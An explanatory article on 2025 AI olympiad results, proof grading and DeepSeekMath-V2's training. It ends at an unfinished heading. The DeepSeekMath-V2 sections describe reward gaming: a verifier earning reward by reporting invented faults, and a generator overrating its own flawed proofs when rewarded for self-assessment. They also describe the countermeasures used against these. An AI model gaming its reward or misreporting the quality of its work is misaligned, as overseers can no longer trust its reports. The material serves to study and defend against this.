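# AI olympiad proofs in natural language: the 2025 gold-level results, DeepSeekMath-V2 and how the proofs were graded

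## How an olympiad proof is set and graded

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest for secondary-school students, who answer every problem with a written proof. In July 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) and OpenAI each announced that a language model had scored 35 of 42 points on that year's problems, enough for a gold medal. In November the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeekMath-V2, a model whose weights anyone can download. It reached gold level on the same problems and scored 118 of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates. All three systems wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. No computer checked those proofs, so each score is a reader's judgement, and its reliability depends on who graded the proofs and by what rules.

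### The two contests

The IMO sets six problems over two days. Under the IMO's *General Regulations* (2025), contestants have four and a half hours each day for three problems and may bring writing and drawing instruments but no books or calculators. They receive a whole number of points from 0 to 7 on each problem, so a perfect score is 42. The problems normally get harder over each day, so 3 and 6 are usually the hardest. Epoch AI (2025), a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that problems 1 and 4 might be routine for a competent mathematics undergraduate, while 3 and 6 are sometimes very difficult even for professional mathematicians.

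The Putnam has twelve problems, all taken in one day. The *2025 Putnam Instructions for Supervisors* (2025), from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the contest, prescribe two three-hour sessions, with problems A1 to A6 in the first and B1 to B6 in the second. Each problem is worth 10 points, for a total of 120, according to Rutgers' *General information about the Putnam Exam*. Students have an average of half an hour per problem, compared with an hour and a half at the IMO, and may need university calculus and algebra. According to MAA's *Results of the 85th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, 3,988 students took the 2024 exam; the top score was 90 and the median was 2.

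### Why a proof is harder to grade than an answer

Many mathematics tests for AI ask for a number, which a program can compare with the answer key. Some olympiad problems do too. Problem 5 of the 2024 IMO asked how many attempts a snail needs to guarantee that it can cross a grid of 2024 rows with hidden monsters in it. The answer is 3, which is small enough to guess. A solution must also prove that three attempts are always enough and that two are not, and Epoch AI says a correct answer without that proof is worth at most 1 point. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) warns that even when the final answer is right, the steps leading to it may contain substantial errors. Other problems begin with "prove that" and state the conclusion, so there is no answer to compare.

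Someone has to read the argument to grade it, which is difficult because every proof leaves things out. Evan Chen, an olympiad coach who graded at the IMO in 2024 and 2025, describes the problem in his *Contest Rules FAQs*. When a student writes a phrase like "it's easy to see", the grader has to ask whether the student knows why the claim holds or is bluffing, and the claim may well be true in both cases. Chen treats this as a question of mathematics, not style, since students lose no points for clumsy writing that the grader can follow.

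### How a script loses points

Graders work from a marking scheme, which sets in advance how many points each kind of progress earns. According to Chen, the traditional scale gives 7 points for a solved problem, 6 for a solution with a tiny slip that the contestant could repair, 5 for one with a small gap that isn't central to the argument, 2 for a lot of genuine progress, 1 for some significant progress, and 0 for special cases and busy work. Scores of 3 and 4 are rare.

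An invented problem, far too easy for the IMO, illustrates the grading scale: find all primes *p* for which *p*² + 2 is also prime. The answer is *p* = 3, and the following full proof earns 7 points. A prime other than 3 leaves remainder 1 or 2 on division by 3, so its square leaves remainder 1, and *p*² + 2 is a multiple of 3. It is also larger than 3, so it cannot be prime. For *p* = 3, the value is 11, which is prime.

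Suppose a contestant writes instead that every prime above 3 has the form 6*k* + 1, computes (6*k* + 1)² + 2 = 36*k*² + 12*k* + 3, points out the factor 3, and settles *p* = 2 and *p* = 3 by hand. The answer and the algebra are right, but 5, 11 and 17 have the form 6*k* + 5, so the proof misses about half of all primes. The same calculation would have covered them. A lenient grader might call the omission a slip and give 6, while a stricter one might call it a gap and give 5. Written guidance does not fully settle the score. *How to Use the Grading Tool*, the research institute INSAIT's instructions for people who grade model-written solutions, lists missing an easily settled edge case as a one-point fault, but half of all primes is arguably too many to count as an edge case.

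Another contestant tries 5, 7, 11 and 13, gets 27, 51, 123 and 171, notices that all four results are multiples of 3, and claims that this always happens. Every sentence in that script is true, but it would earn 1 point or none because checking four primes doesn't prove the claim for any other prime.

Points on such a list often do not simply add up. In *Guidance for problem captains* (2025), Chen describes schemes that graders summarise as "2 + 2 = 7", where either half of a two-part problem earns 2 points and both halves earn all 7. An otherwise complete proof that omits the base case of an induction may lose 1 point, but writing only the base case would earn nothing. Naming a relevant theorem usually earns nothing either. The IMC is a separate mathematics competition from the IMO, and its *Marking schemes day 2* awards 0 marks for merely mentioning Dirichlet's theorem on a problem whose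 official solution uses it.

These conventions are meant to make a contestant's total roughly seven times the number of problems solved. Not every IMO marking scheme follows them. In *Against exploitable rubrics* (2024), Chen complains that more and more schemes simply add up points for small items, which rewards students for hunting for partial credit. The British team's 2025 scores, listed in the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025), still clearly show the traditional pattern. Six students on six problems received 36 scores, of which 32 were either 0 or 7.

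### Coordination

The IMO's grading procedure is called coordination, and it begins before the exam. For each problem, the host country supplies a group of graders, called coordinators, led by a problem captain. They draft the marking scheme, and the Jury, made up of the leaders of all the national teams, approves it. *IMO 2024 and 2025* (Chen, 2025) describes this process for the snail problem. The coordinators first tried the problem themselves. They then spent most of a day writing down what partial progress might look like, before seeing any student's paper, and ended with a list of items lettered A to K. For almost all scripts, only two of these items mattered, each worth one point.

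A marking scheme does not always anticipate what students write. For problem 3 of 2025, Chen's team argued at length about a deduction that he thinks no student ever made. The scheme also left out several mistakes that students made, such as a construction that was wrong at a single value.

After the exam, each country's leader and deputy leader read their own students' work, and the coordinators read it independently. Chen read scripts on the snail problem from about three in the afternoon until one in the morning. Two coordinators then meet the country's representatives to go through the scores. The leader makes the best honest case for the student, translating where necessary. The coordinators, with perhaps a hundred other scripts on the same problem in mind, try to hold everyone to one standard. Joseph Myers, who chaired the committee that selected the 2024 problems, wrote in a forum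 thread that Jiang (2025) opened as *Blind Speculation about IMO 2025* that leaders are good at finding remarks that vaguely resemble something on the marking scheme, and coordinators are good at refusing to give marks for them. The meetings are friendlier than this suggests. At the online IMO of 2020, Chen several times offered a higher score than the leader had asked for, because he had deciphered a passage that matched an item on the scheme.

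When the two sides agree, they sign the score. If they can't agree, the case goes to the problem captain, then to the chief coordinator, and as a last resort to the Jury, which votes. According to Chen, no case in 2024 came close to reaching the Jury.

More than one person reviews each mark in this process. *A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* stresses the confidential marking schemes, the leaders' input and the discussions among coordinators and captains that keep marks consistent. A mathematician who reads a machine's proof at home has none of these, which is one reason people later disputed who had graded the 2025 results.

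The Putnam has no such meeting. Nobody argues on the student's behalf, and the graders' scores are final. In *A Conversation About the Putnam Competition* (2017), Kedlaya, Savitt and Walden report that two or three people grade each problem and that they use almost only the scores 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. Kedlaya believes that avoiding the middle scores saves time, since there are some 3,000 papers to read in a weekend. A later round rechecks the top papers, generally about 200. The score table in MAA's *2024 Putnam Competition Announcement of Winners* (2025) shows the same pattern: of the roughly 3,400 solutions from the top 504 students, just two received a 4, 5 or 6. Savitt takes a 9 to mean more or less a full solution, with a small calculation error near the end or a minor piece of justification missing. A total of 118 requires either two such nines or a single 8, with full marks on everything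 else.

### Where the medal lines fall

The IMO Jury sets the scores needed for medals each year, after coordination. At most half the contestants can receive medals unless two thirds of the Jury agree to more, and gold, silver and bronze should be in a ratio of roughly 1 : 2 : 3. Under a procedure introduced in 2015, the Jury votes on charts of medal numbers without seeing the corresponding scores, so that leaders cannot easily vote to benefit their own students (Myers, 2026, *Analysis of IMO medal boundary choices*).

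In 2025 the Jury gave medals to 321 of the 630 contestants, six more than half. Under the 1:2:3 ratio of gold to silver to bronze, about 54 of the medals should have been gold, but a tie at 35 points made that impossible. The IMO's *Team Score Distribution* places a contestant with 35 points 27th, so 26 students scored higher. The Jury set the gold cutoff at 35 and awarded 72 golds, so 46 students must have scored exactly 35. Excluding them would have left only 26 golds. The cutoffs for silver and bronze were 28 and 19.

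The gold cutoff of 35 points equals five full solutions at 7 points each. All three British gold medallists scored 7 on five problems and 0 on problem 6. A contestant, human or machine, who scored 0 on problem 6 and lost a single point elsewhere finished with 34 and a silver medal.

The gold cut-off also varies widely from year to year. According to IMO's *Results*, it was 24 points in 2021, 34 in 2022 and 29 in 2024. Epoch AI calls medals "a fickle metric" for machines because the cut-off depends only on how that year's contestants did, and problems that are hard for people need not be hard for a computer. Chen likewise finds the comparison more distracting than helpful and advises readers to look at the problems and solutions themselves.

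### Proofs that a program can check

The proofs discussed so far are in natural language, meaning ordinary mathematical prose that a reader has to judge. In a formal proof, the author writes both the theorem and the argument in a computer language such as Lean, in enough detail for a program to check every step. The program rejects any step that isn't justified, and there is no partial credit. If it accepts the proof, the stated theorem follows.

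The reader then has to trust that the formal statement matches the original problem. If someone writes the invented problem about primes in Lean as "if *p* and *p*² + 2 are both prime, then *p* = 3", the statement looks right and has a correct formal proof. But it leaves out half of the problem, which is to show that 3 works, so the checker would pass a proof that an IMO grader might mark down to 6. A person has to compare the formal statement with the original wording, because no program does this with certainty. When a problem asks for a value, someone must also decide what counts as giving one, because "the smallest number with the required property" is formally a correct answer to the snail problem.

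In the thread that Jiang opened, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard pointed out that AI teams choose their own formal versions of the problems and could try several until one suits the machine. He had suggested an official Lean translation to the 2025 organisers and received no reply. Myers added that even checking that a Lean file validly proves the right statement is more complicated than one might hope. Still, these checks are narrow, and one careful translation serves every contestant, whereas a grader of natural-language proofs has to judge each line of each new script correctly. But *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* notes that Lean remains far from the language in which most people teach and do mathematics.

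### Silver in 2024

The best machine result before 2025 came from formal proof. At the 2024 IMO, Google DeepMind used AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean, and AlphaGeometry 2, which handles Euclidean geometry in its own specialised language. People first translated the problems into formal language by hand. AlphaProof then solved problems 1, 2 and 6, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved problem 4. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while students have four and a half hours for three problems. Epoch AI did not think the delay mattered much, arguing that engineers can usually make a system faster later.

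Almost no student solved problem 6, but AlphaProof did, by applying the given condition repeatedly in a long case-by-case analysis. Epoch AI had reservations about this proof because it thought no person would want to read it. None of the seven solutions in the organisers' own guide looks like it. A coordinator would have found such a script miserable to grade, but its ugliness made no difference to Lean's check.

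Four full solutions earned 28 points, enough for silver but one point short of gold. In Jiang's thread, Ralph Furman argued that the result was morally a gold, since any student able to solve those four problems would surely have picked up a point on the other two. Myers disagreed, saying that partial credit on the hardest problems is difficult to get and that the most obvious ideas may earn nothing. The two unsolved problems were 3 and 5. On problem 5, the snail problem, the marking scheme gave one point for either of two ideas, which would have been enough for gold.

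## Sitting the exam: the gold-level runs at IMO 2025

Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's models each scored 35 points, with full marks on problems 1 to 5 and none on problem 6. The exam conditions appear similar, but the two companies disclosed different things about their methods, and both withheld details that matter for comparing a model with a student.

### The two runs

Google used an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini model reasons at length about hard problems. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that the model worked from the official problem statements and finished its proofs within the contest's time limit. It used "parallel thinking", exploring several possible solutions at once, and could combine them before giving an answer. Google had trained it with new reinforcement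 learning techniques (methods that reward a model for good outputs) on data that included theorem proving. Google also included some general advice on approaching IMO problems in the model's instructions and gave it access to a curated collection of good solutions. Luong and Lockhart do not explain whether the model could consult that collection during the exam, which students could not do, or only learned from it beforehand.

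OpenAI used an experimental reasoning model that a core team of three, Alex Wei, Sheryl Hsu and Noam Brown, had prepared in a final push of about two months. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* (2025) describes two sessions of four and a half hours without the internet or mathematical software. Neither company used Lean, which Willison (2025) notes would have counted as a tool. The team combined general-purpose reinforcement learning for tasks whose results are hard to check with much more test-time compute, the computation spent on a problem after training. Hsu told Scientific American that they had increased the model's thinking time to hours and that the gains were surprising. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI’s IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, Brown added that the system also ran computations in parallel,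 with several agents involved, but declined to describe the techniques.

Parallel computation makes the time limit hard to interpret. A student gets four and a half hours of thinking, while a system that runs a hundred attempts in parallel fits 450 hours of work into the same session. Luong and Lockhart don't give the number of attempts or their cost, and neither did OpenAI's team in its interviews. According to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025), each model could submit only one solution per problem, but that rule doesn't limit how many drafts a system can write and discard first.

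*A brief perspective from an IMO coordinator* asks whether the companies had posted their exact prompts, since a few extra words can make an olympiad problem much easier. In Problem 4, for instance, the terms of a sequence all turn out to be multiples of 6, and the coordinator would call it cheating if the prompt contained the number 6 anywhere. Luong and Lockhart describe their advice to the model as general but do not reproduce it.

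Google planned to give a version of its model to mathematicians and other trusted testers, and then to paying subscribers. By early August the public could use a version of Deep Think, though Epoch AI pointed out that it was not the version that had won gold. OpenAI did not use its model's new methods in GPT-5, its next major release. Hsu hoped to build them into later models, and Brown wanted mathematicians to have access but had not worked out how. Outsiders could read both sets of proofs but could not rerun either system.

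### The problems

The nearest thing to an agreed measure of olympiad difficulty is Evan Chen's Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS), which rises in steps of 5. A 5 is very easy by olympiad standards and a 50 is brutal. Chen rated the six problems of IMO 2025 at 5, 20, 25, 15, 15 and 50. Chen (2025), in *Math Olympiad Hardness Scale (MOHS)*, warns that the ratings are subjective. He already had second thoughts about publishing them when he wrote, as vEnhance (2024) in *MOHS was a mistake*, that his students stopped thinking clearly when they argued about difficulty.

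Problem 1, the easiest for people, starts with a triangle of dots that has *n* dots along each side. Together, *n* lines pass through every dot. Contestants had to find how many of these lines can be "sunny", meaning parallel to none of the triangle's sides. The answer is 0, 1 or 3. Chen (2025), in *IMO 2025 Solution Notes*, counts the 3(*n* − 1) dots on the outer edge. A line that doesn't run along a side passes through at most two of them, so *n* such lines cover at most 2*n*, which is too few when *n* is 4 or more. Some line must therefore run along a side. Deleting it leaves a smaller triangle with the same number of sunny lines, and repeating this brings *n* down to 3, where checking a few cases completes the proof.

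The models used a longer argument. The proof in Google DeepMind's *Gemini Deep Think for International Mathematical Olympiad 2025* (2025) first uses algebra to find where all the lines parallel to the sides must lie, then removes them together, shifts the remaining dots into a corner, and makes the same count as Chen. Epoch AI found OpenAI's argument logically similar and suspects that both models used algebra because they lack the spatial intuition that makes the smaller triangle obvious to a person.

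Problem 2, which Epoch AI calls a grind, asks for a proof that a certain line is tangent to a certain circle. Google's model added a point that completes a parallelogram, calculated some lengths by trigonometry, and showed that the line touches the circle at that point. Chen arrives at the same point by comparing angles.

In problem 4, each term of an infinite sequence is the sum of the three largest proper divisors of the previous term. If a term is 72, the next is 36 + 24 + 18 = 78, and the sequence then stays at 78. Google's proof shows that an odd term would make the sequence decrease forever, which is impossible for positive integers, and it similarly rules out terms that are not multiples of 3. Every term must therefore be a multiple of 6, which leaves few possibilities.

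Problem 5 is a game in which Alice must keep a running total within a limit set by a number λ, while Bazza must keep a running total of squares within a separate limit. If λ is above 1/√2, Alice wins by playing 0 until she can make a move so large that Bazza has no legal move. If λ is below 1/√2, Bazza wins by always playing the largest number allowed. Epoch AI judged that on problems 3, 4 and 5 the models took the same straightforward approach that people take.

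None of the gold-level runs solved Problem 6, which asks for the smallest number of rectangular tiles that can cover a 2025 × 2025 grid so that exactly one square in each row and each column stays uncovered. The minimum is 2112. An obvious attempt uses 4048 tiles by leaving the diagonal uncovered and filling the rest of each row with strips, one each in the first and last rows and two in every other row. Epoch AI infers from the published scores that no language model found the minimum, let alone a proof that fewer tiles can't work. Hsu told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI's team had spent a lot of computation on the problem and that the model's output was "No answer".

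### One step of OpenAI's proof

Problem 3 has the highest rating of the five that the models solved. It concerns functions *f* from the positive integers to the positive integers such that *f*(*a*) divides *b*ᵃ − *f*(*b*)ᶠ⁽ᵃ⁾ for all *a* and *b*. The task is to find how large *f*(*n*) can be relative to *n*. The answer is at most 4*n*, and most of the work in proving it is choosing useful values of *a* and *b*.

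An early part of the proof shows that, unless *f*(*n*) = *n* for every *n*, the function equals 1 at every odd prime. OpenAI's model then had to show that in this remaining case no odd prime divides any value of *f*. Suppose an odd prime *r* divides *f*(*n*). With *a* = *n* and *b* = *r*, the condition is that *f*(*n*) divides *r*ⁿ − *f*(*r*)ᶠ⁽ⁿ⁾, which equals *r*ⁿ − 1 because *f*(*r*) = 1. Since *r* divides *f*(*n*), it also divides *r*ⁿ − 1. But *r* divides *r*ⁿ, so it would have to divide the difference, 1, which no prime does. Every value of *f* is therefore a power of 2.

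The model's own version, which Epoch AI reproduces, is much more clipped. It ends "difference -1 mod r, impossible. So cannot." It also works out that *r* divides *n* but never uses this. The detour is harmless, and Google's proof contains the same one in fuller prose. Chen proves the whole step in one line. A formal proof in the Lean community's *IMO 2025 Q3*, based on Chen's solution, uses the same *a* and *b*, so a program has checked this reasoning, though not the model's wording of it.

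The rest of the solution limits which power of 2 can occur. Taking *b* = 3 shows that *f*(*n*) divides 3ⁿ − 1. When *n* = 4, 3ⁿ − 1 is 80, and the largest power of 2 that divides 80 is 16, or 4*n*. A function with *f*(4) = 16 exists, so the bound of 4*n* cannot be improved.

Wei admitted to Sequoia Capital that the style of the proofs was "a little atrocious". The team considered asking ChatGPT to rewrite them, but posted the originals for transparency. Some are five to ten pages long.

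### Public models on the same problems

MathArena, a project at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, tests models on new contests before the solutions can get into their training data. In *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) asked each model for four answers to every problem and gave the anonymised proofs to two independent human judges. The project helped the models considerably by having them write 32 drafts of each answer and judge the drafts against one another in a knockout tournament. Only the winning draft went to the human judges.

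Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the models released before the contest, averaged 31.6%, or about 13 points. Grok 4 averaged 21.4%. GPT-5, which came out after the contest, reached 38.1%, or 16 points, still short of the 19 a student needed for bronze. Despite its low average, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved problem 3 in at least one of its four answers and came fairly close on problems 4 and 5, according to Epoch AI. No public model solved problem 1.

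Huang and Yang (2025), in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, got far more out of the same model without any further training. They had noticed that Gemini almost always used up its allowance of 32,768 tokens (the units of text in which a model reads and writes) before it could finish an IMO problem, so they split the work into stages:

1. The model writes a solution, under instructions that put rigour ahead of the final answer.
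2. It reviews and improves that solution with a fresh allowance.
3. The same model, now prompted as a strict grader, lists every fault as either a critical error or a gap in the justification.
4. It checks the list, because some of the reported faults are not real.
5. It corrects the solution and sends it back to the grader.

The last three stages repeat. The program accepts a solution only after it passes the grader five times, and discards one that keeps failing. On problem 3, Huang and Yang started from 20 separate attempts. They report complete solutions to problems 1 to 5, and later got the same result with Grok 4 and GPT-5.

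Their first version drew an objection because it included hints telling the model to try induction on problem 1 and analytic geometry on problem 2. Huang and Yang replied that these are standard methods and that a larger system would assign an agent to each of them anyway. That is partly fair, but a person who already knows which method works saves the system from exploring the ones that don't. Google's advice to its model was general, whereas these hints were for particular problems. Huang and Yang later removed both hints and still obtained solutions, though with more computation, which largely answers the objection. It is still unclear how often the loop succeeds.

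Epoch AI also cautioned that nobody had independently verified the result. The paper prints the proofs in full so readers can judge them, but its headline accuracy of about 85.7% is slightly higher than five problems out of six (83.3%). MathArena ran a better test by trying the published code on the 2025 IMC, a contest for university students held after the code's release. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 57.7% by itself and 94.5% with the loop, enough for third place among 434 human participants.

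### The formal systems

Two other companies solved problems 1 to 5 with formal proofs. ByteDance's Seed-Prover writes proofs in Lean and uses a separate engine for geometry. People first translated the problems into formal language. ByteDance (2025) says the system earned an official 30 points, a silver-medal score, after three days of work, and proved problem 1 only after the competition. The technical paper, *Seed-Prover* (2025), reports five solved problems, including problem 1.

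| Problem | MOHS | Google and OpenAI | Seed-Prover, official score | Seed-Prover's search time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 days, finished after the contest |
| 2 | 20 | 7 | 7 | 2 seconds |
| 3 | 25 | 7 | 7 | 3 days |
| 4 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 3 days |
| 5 | 15 | 7 | 7 | 1 day |
| 6 | 50 | 0 | 0 | no proof |

For problems 3 and 4, the system used its most compute-intensive setting. In this setting, it generates thousands of conjectures about a problem, tries to prove or disprove each one, and keeps those it can prove for possible use in the main proof. After days of this, it picks a few hundred of the most promising and attempts the main proof again. The finished proofs of problems 1 and 4 are each about 4,000 lines long.

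According to *Aristotle* (2025), Seed-Prover writes a whole Lean proof and repairs it until the checker accepts it, while Harmonic's Aristotle builds its proof one step at a time, using a model that reasons in ordinary language to guide the search. Google's and OpenAI's models produced their proofs faster than Seed-Prover and needed no translation into Lean, but people had to judge them.

### How much was new

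Epoch AI argued that the gold medals revealed little about new AI capabilities because the contest happened to be a poor test of them. Five of the six problems were rated 25 or lower for difficulty, which had happened at only one other IMO since 2000. The sixth was rated 50, as only two other problems had been in that period. The models solved the first five and failed the sixth, so their limit could lie anywhere between those levels. Deep Think had already solved a problem rated 30 from the US national olympiad that May. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 at the 2024 IMO, so the new results could not show that language models had caught up with it.

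This argument relies on human ratings, and the table gives a reason to be careful with them. Problem 1 is rated 5, yet no public model on MathArena solved it, and Seed-Prover took longer on it than on any other problem it solved. *Seed-Prover* cautions that the scale may not fit the difficulty of proving a problem in Lean. Solving all five was harder for a machine than the ratings suggest. But Epoch AI also based its argument on the proofs themselves, in which it found no kind of idea that earlier models had not already shown. Huang and Yang's result supports that reading, since a model already on sale to the public could produce all five proofs with enough checking and rewriting.

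The change was in reliability, as Epoch AI acknowledged. Google's and OpenAI's models each produced five complete proofs with one submission per problem, while Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged less than a third of the marks even after choosing among 32 drafts. A system with an 80% chance of a complete proof on each of the five problems would get all five only about one time in three, and two such systems would both do so about one time in nine. This calculation treats the ten proofs as independent, which they were not, and a company whose model had failed might not have announced the result. Even so, the models' success rate on problems like these was probably high.

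A system that may write many drafts but submit only one has to identify which draft, if any, is correct. On problem 6, Huang and Yang's loop with Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an argument that 4048 tiles are necessary. The argument assumes that each tile lies entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the bare squares, but a tile several rows high can be to the left of the bare square in one row and to the right of it in another. OpenAI's model gave no answer. Both responses score 0 points at the IMO, but no answer is far more useful than a flawed proof to a reader who cannot check the mathematics. Brown told Sequoia Capital that a Stanford professor had sent him the same hard problem after each new reasoning model. He said the earlier models had returned wrong solutions, while this one recognised that it could not solve the problem. One olympiad problem and one anecdote are thin evidence,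 and OpenAI did not explain how it had trained the model to withhold answers.

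## Training a model to check its own proofs: DeepSeekMath-V2

DeepSeek, unlike OpenAI, published a method for training a model to recognise its own failed proofs. Training for mathematical reasoning usually rewards only a correct final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious gaps. DeepSeek therefore first trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it. It then used the verifier's scores as the reward for training a generator, which writes the proofs.

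### The verifier

The team collected 17,503 problems from the contest pages of Art of Problem Solving, an online forum for competition mathematics. It favoured olympiads, team selection tests and post-2010 problems that explicitly ask for a proof. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote the proofs and revised them over several rounds, because its first attempts tended to be short and full of errors. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. They gave 1 to a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 to a sound argument with minor errors or missing details, and 0 to a proof with a fatal error or critical gap.

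This scale is coarser than the IMO's, since IMO scores of 5 and 6 would probably both become 0.5. A proof that relies on a result from a paper cannot score 1 unless it also proves that result.

The verifier receives the problem, the proof and the scoring rules, but no reference solution. It writes an analysis and ends with a score. If the expert's score is *s* and the verifier's is *s*′, the verifier's reward is 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, provided that its response follows the required format. For a proof that the expert scored 0, the reward is 0 if the verifier gives it 1, 0.5 if it gives 0.5, and 1 if it gives 0.

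### Meta-verification

This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can earn all of it with invented faults. For example, the flawed proof about primes from the first section covers 7 and 13 but omits 5 and 11. An expert might give it 0.5. A verifier that also gives 0.5 but reports a nonexistent mistake in the algebra earns the full reward. A generator that revised the proof based on that report would rewrite a correct line and still omit 5 and 11.

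DeepSeek's remedy was meta-verification, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Experts rated a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team trained another model, the meta-verifier, on their ratings. An analysis gets 0 if all its reported faults are imaginary and 0.5 if some are. It gets 1 if they are all real, the wording is accurate and the score fits. The team multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so the analysis with the invented algebra mistake now gets no reward.

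On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its proof scores stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier gave these ratings, and training had rewarded the verifier for getting high ratings from that same model. Human ratings of the analyses before and after would have been better evidence.

Meta-verification also catches invented faults but not missed ones. Under its instructions, the model must accept any analysis that reports no faults, even when the proof is obviously wrong. Missed faults lower the verifier's reward only through the comparison with the expert's score.

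### Rewarding honest self-assessment

At first the generator simply earned the verifier's score for its proof. It could repair a proof when the verifier pointed out the faults. But when the team asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the verifier easily found flaws. The team therefore began to reward self-verification, the generator's assessment of its own proof by the verifier's standards:

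reward = 0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × assessment score

The proof score comes from the verifier. The assessment score measures how close the generator's own score is to the verifier's, by the same formula as before, multiplied by the meta-verification rating. A response in the wrong format earns nothing. With a meta-verification rating of 1, the rewards are:

| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's own score | Reward |
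|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.38 + 0.12 = 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 + 0.24 = 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 = 0 |

For any given proof, the generator earns the most by scoring it honestly. But proof quality affects the reward more than honesty does, and a half-right proof that the generator rates as perfect still earns twice as much as a failed proof that it rates as a failure. The generator therefore does best by finding and fixing as many faults as it can before it finishes. Its instructions also include a threat: "If you cheat, we will know, and you will be penalized!"

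Under this formula, however, the generator gains by calling a proof perfect whenever it is more likely than not to be perfect. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of being perfect and is otherwise worthless. Claiming a 1 earns an average assessment score of 0.6, compared with 0.5 for claiming 0.5 and 0.4 for claiming 0. One favourable self-assessment is therefore weak evidence that a proof is perfect.

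### Labelling without people

As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder to find, and the verifier needed new scored examples to keep up. Experts could not score them fast enough. The team first gave the experts several verifier analyses of each proof, so that they could review reported faults instead of searching for them. Reviewing reported faults is what the meta-verifier does, so the team then automated this step as well:

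1. The verifier analyses each proof *n* times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault *m* times, and the analysis stands if most of these checks confirm it.
3. If at least *k* of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis turns up a genuine fault, the proof receives a 1. The team discards any remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

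If five of eight analyses find nothing wrong with the flawed proof about primes and three point out the missing primes, a majority vote would pass the proof. DeepSeek's rule gives it 0.5, as long as *k* is no more than 3, because a confirmed fault counts no matter how many analyses miss it.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human scoring entirely. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figures. If every analysis misses a fault, the proof receives a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of fault.

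Each round of training started with the verifier and then turned it into a proof generator. This produced a single model that could write, check and revise proofs.

### Thousands of drafts

The model can write at most 128,000 tokens in one attempt. On hard problems it often found faults in its proof but had no room left to fix them. DeepSeek first tried feeding the proof and its self-assessment back to the model, for up to eight attempts. It tested this on 31 problems from the 2024 IMO shortlist, using its own verifier to mark the proofs. Proofs improved with more attempts, and the ones the model scored highest out of 32 such runs were much better than the average run.

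For the contests, the team used a far larger search. It starts with 64 proofs of a problem and checks each one 64 times. In each round, the program takes the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each one separately with eight analyses from its checks, giving priority to those that found faults. The model writes a new proof from each pair, for 64 × 8 = 512 revisions. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. A search that runs all 16 rounds produces 8,256 proofs and, at 64 checks each, more than half a million checks.

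DeepSeek reports no time limit comparable to a student's, and does not say how long the search took or what it cost. Google's and OpenAI's parallel runs in July did stay within the contest's time limit. DeepSeek's scores show what its model can find with a very large amount of test-time compute, so they are only loosely comparable to students' scores.

The 64 checks are a demanding test if the verifier has some chance of detecting a fault. If each check had a one in ten chance of catching a fault, and the checks were independent, the fault would survive all 64 about once in 850 times. But the same model makes all 64 checks, so a fault it cannot detect will survive all of them.

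### The scores

DeepSeekMath-V2 solved problems 1 to 5 of IMO 2025, for 35 points. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad (CMO), it solved four problems completely and earned three sevenths of the credit on problem 6, for a score of 73.8%. Both scores were gold level. On the 2024 Putnam, it solved 11 of the 12 problems completely and made minor errors in the other. It scored 118 points, while the best student scored 90.

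DeepSeek's own experts graded these proofs, without anything like the IMO's coordination. The company did publish proofs, so outsiders can check the marking.

DeepSeek also compared single attempts, without any search, on 91 of its own problems at about the level of China's national high-school league. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in algebra, geometry, number theory, combinatorics and inequalities. This result is the weakest evidence of the group because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and DeepSeek had trained its generator, unlike the other two models, to satisfy that line of verifiers.

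IMO-ProofBench, a set of 60 proof problems with marking guidelines and scores from 0 to 7, allows a wider comparison. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025) built it at Google DeepMind and describe it in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*. The basic half consists mainly of reworded existing problems, ranging from below IMO level to the difficulty of an IMO problem 2 or 5. The advanced half has 30 problems, arranged as five complete exams in the style of the IMO. IMO medallists wrote 18 of them, six are reworded from IMO 2024, and six come unchanged from the 2025 US national olympiad (USAMO).

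DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 99.0% on the basic half and 61.9% on the advanced half, according to the chart in The Decoder's *DeepseekMath-V2 is Deepseek's latest attempt to pop the US AI bubble*. Google's gold-medal version of Deep Think had scored 89.0% and 65.7%. The difference on the advanced half is 8 points out of 210, little more than one problem, and different people graded the two systems, so it doesn't show which was better. Both scores are now well behind the leaders on the advanced half, where Google's research agent Aletheia had reached 91.9% by March 2026.

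### Had the model seen the problems?

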